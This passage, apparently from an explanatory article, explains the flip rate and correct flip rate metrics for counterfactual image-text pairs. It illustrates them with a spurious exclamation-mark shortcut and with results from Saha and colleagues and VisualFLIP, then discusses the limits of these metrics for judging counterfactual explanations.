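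For $N$ such pairs, with inputs $x_i$ and $x'_i$ and opposite true labels $y_i$ and $y'_i$, they report two rates:

$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_i) \neq f(x'_i)\bigr] \qquad \text{CFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_i) = y_i\bigr]\cdot\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x'_i) = y'_i\bigr]$$

The second measure, the correct flip rate, counts a pair only if both predictions are right. Saha and colleagues added it because a surface trigger can inflate the ordinary flip rate. Suppose a model labels a picture harmful if it contains an exclamation mark and harmless otherwise, and exactly one picture in each pair has the mark. The model's flip rate is 100%. If the mark is on the harmful picture in only half the pairs, the model's correct flip rate is 50%.

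With two labels, the flip rate minus the correct flip rate is the share of pairs that the model gets exactly backwards. After Saha and colleagues trained one model to reason about how picture and text combine, its flip rate on the pairs with different pictures rose from 18.5% to 30.9%, but its correct flip rate rose only from 16.3% to 20.6%. The share of backwards flips therefore grew from 2.2% to 10.3%, which would look like an improvement if only the flip rate were reported.

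A model can have a low correct flip rate because its answer didn't change when the image did, or because it changed wrongly. To separate these cases, *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports how often a model repeated the same answer for both images in a pair. It uses 687 pairs with the same question but different correct answers, and this second measure counts only pairs on which the model got at least one answer right. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-4.6V answered both images correctly in similar shares of pairs, 41.6% and 38.7%. But Kimi repeated its answer in only 2.9% of the pairs counted, compared with 26.6% for GLM.

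The correct flip rate tests the classifier's competence. The researchers choose the edits and the right answers beforehand, so there is no explanation to evaluate. A high rate doesn't rule out a shortcut. If the exclamation mark were always on the harmful member, the model would score 100% on both rates without using the picture.

If the correct flip rate were used to judge counterfactual explanations, some of the most useful ones would score poorly. Inserting "brilliantly" leaves the film review negative, so the classifier's new prediction is wrong and the pair doesn't count. Rewriting every sentence makes both predictions correct, so that pair counts, although it doesn't show which sentence the classifier used.
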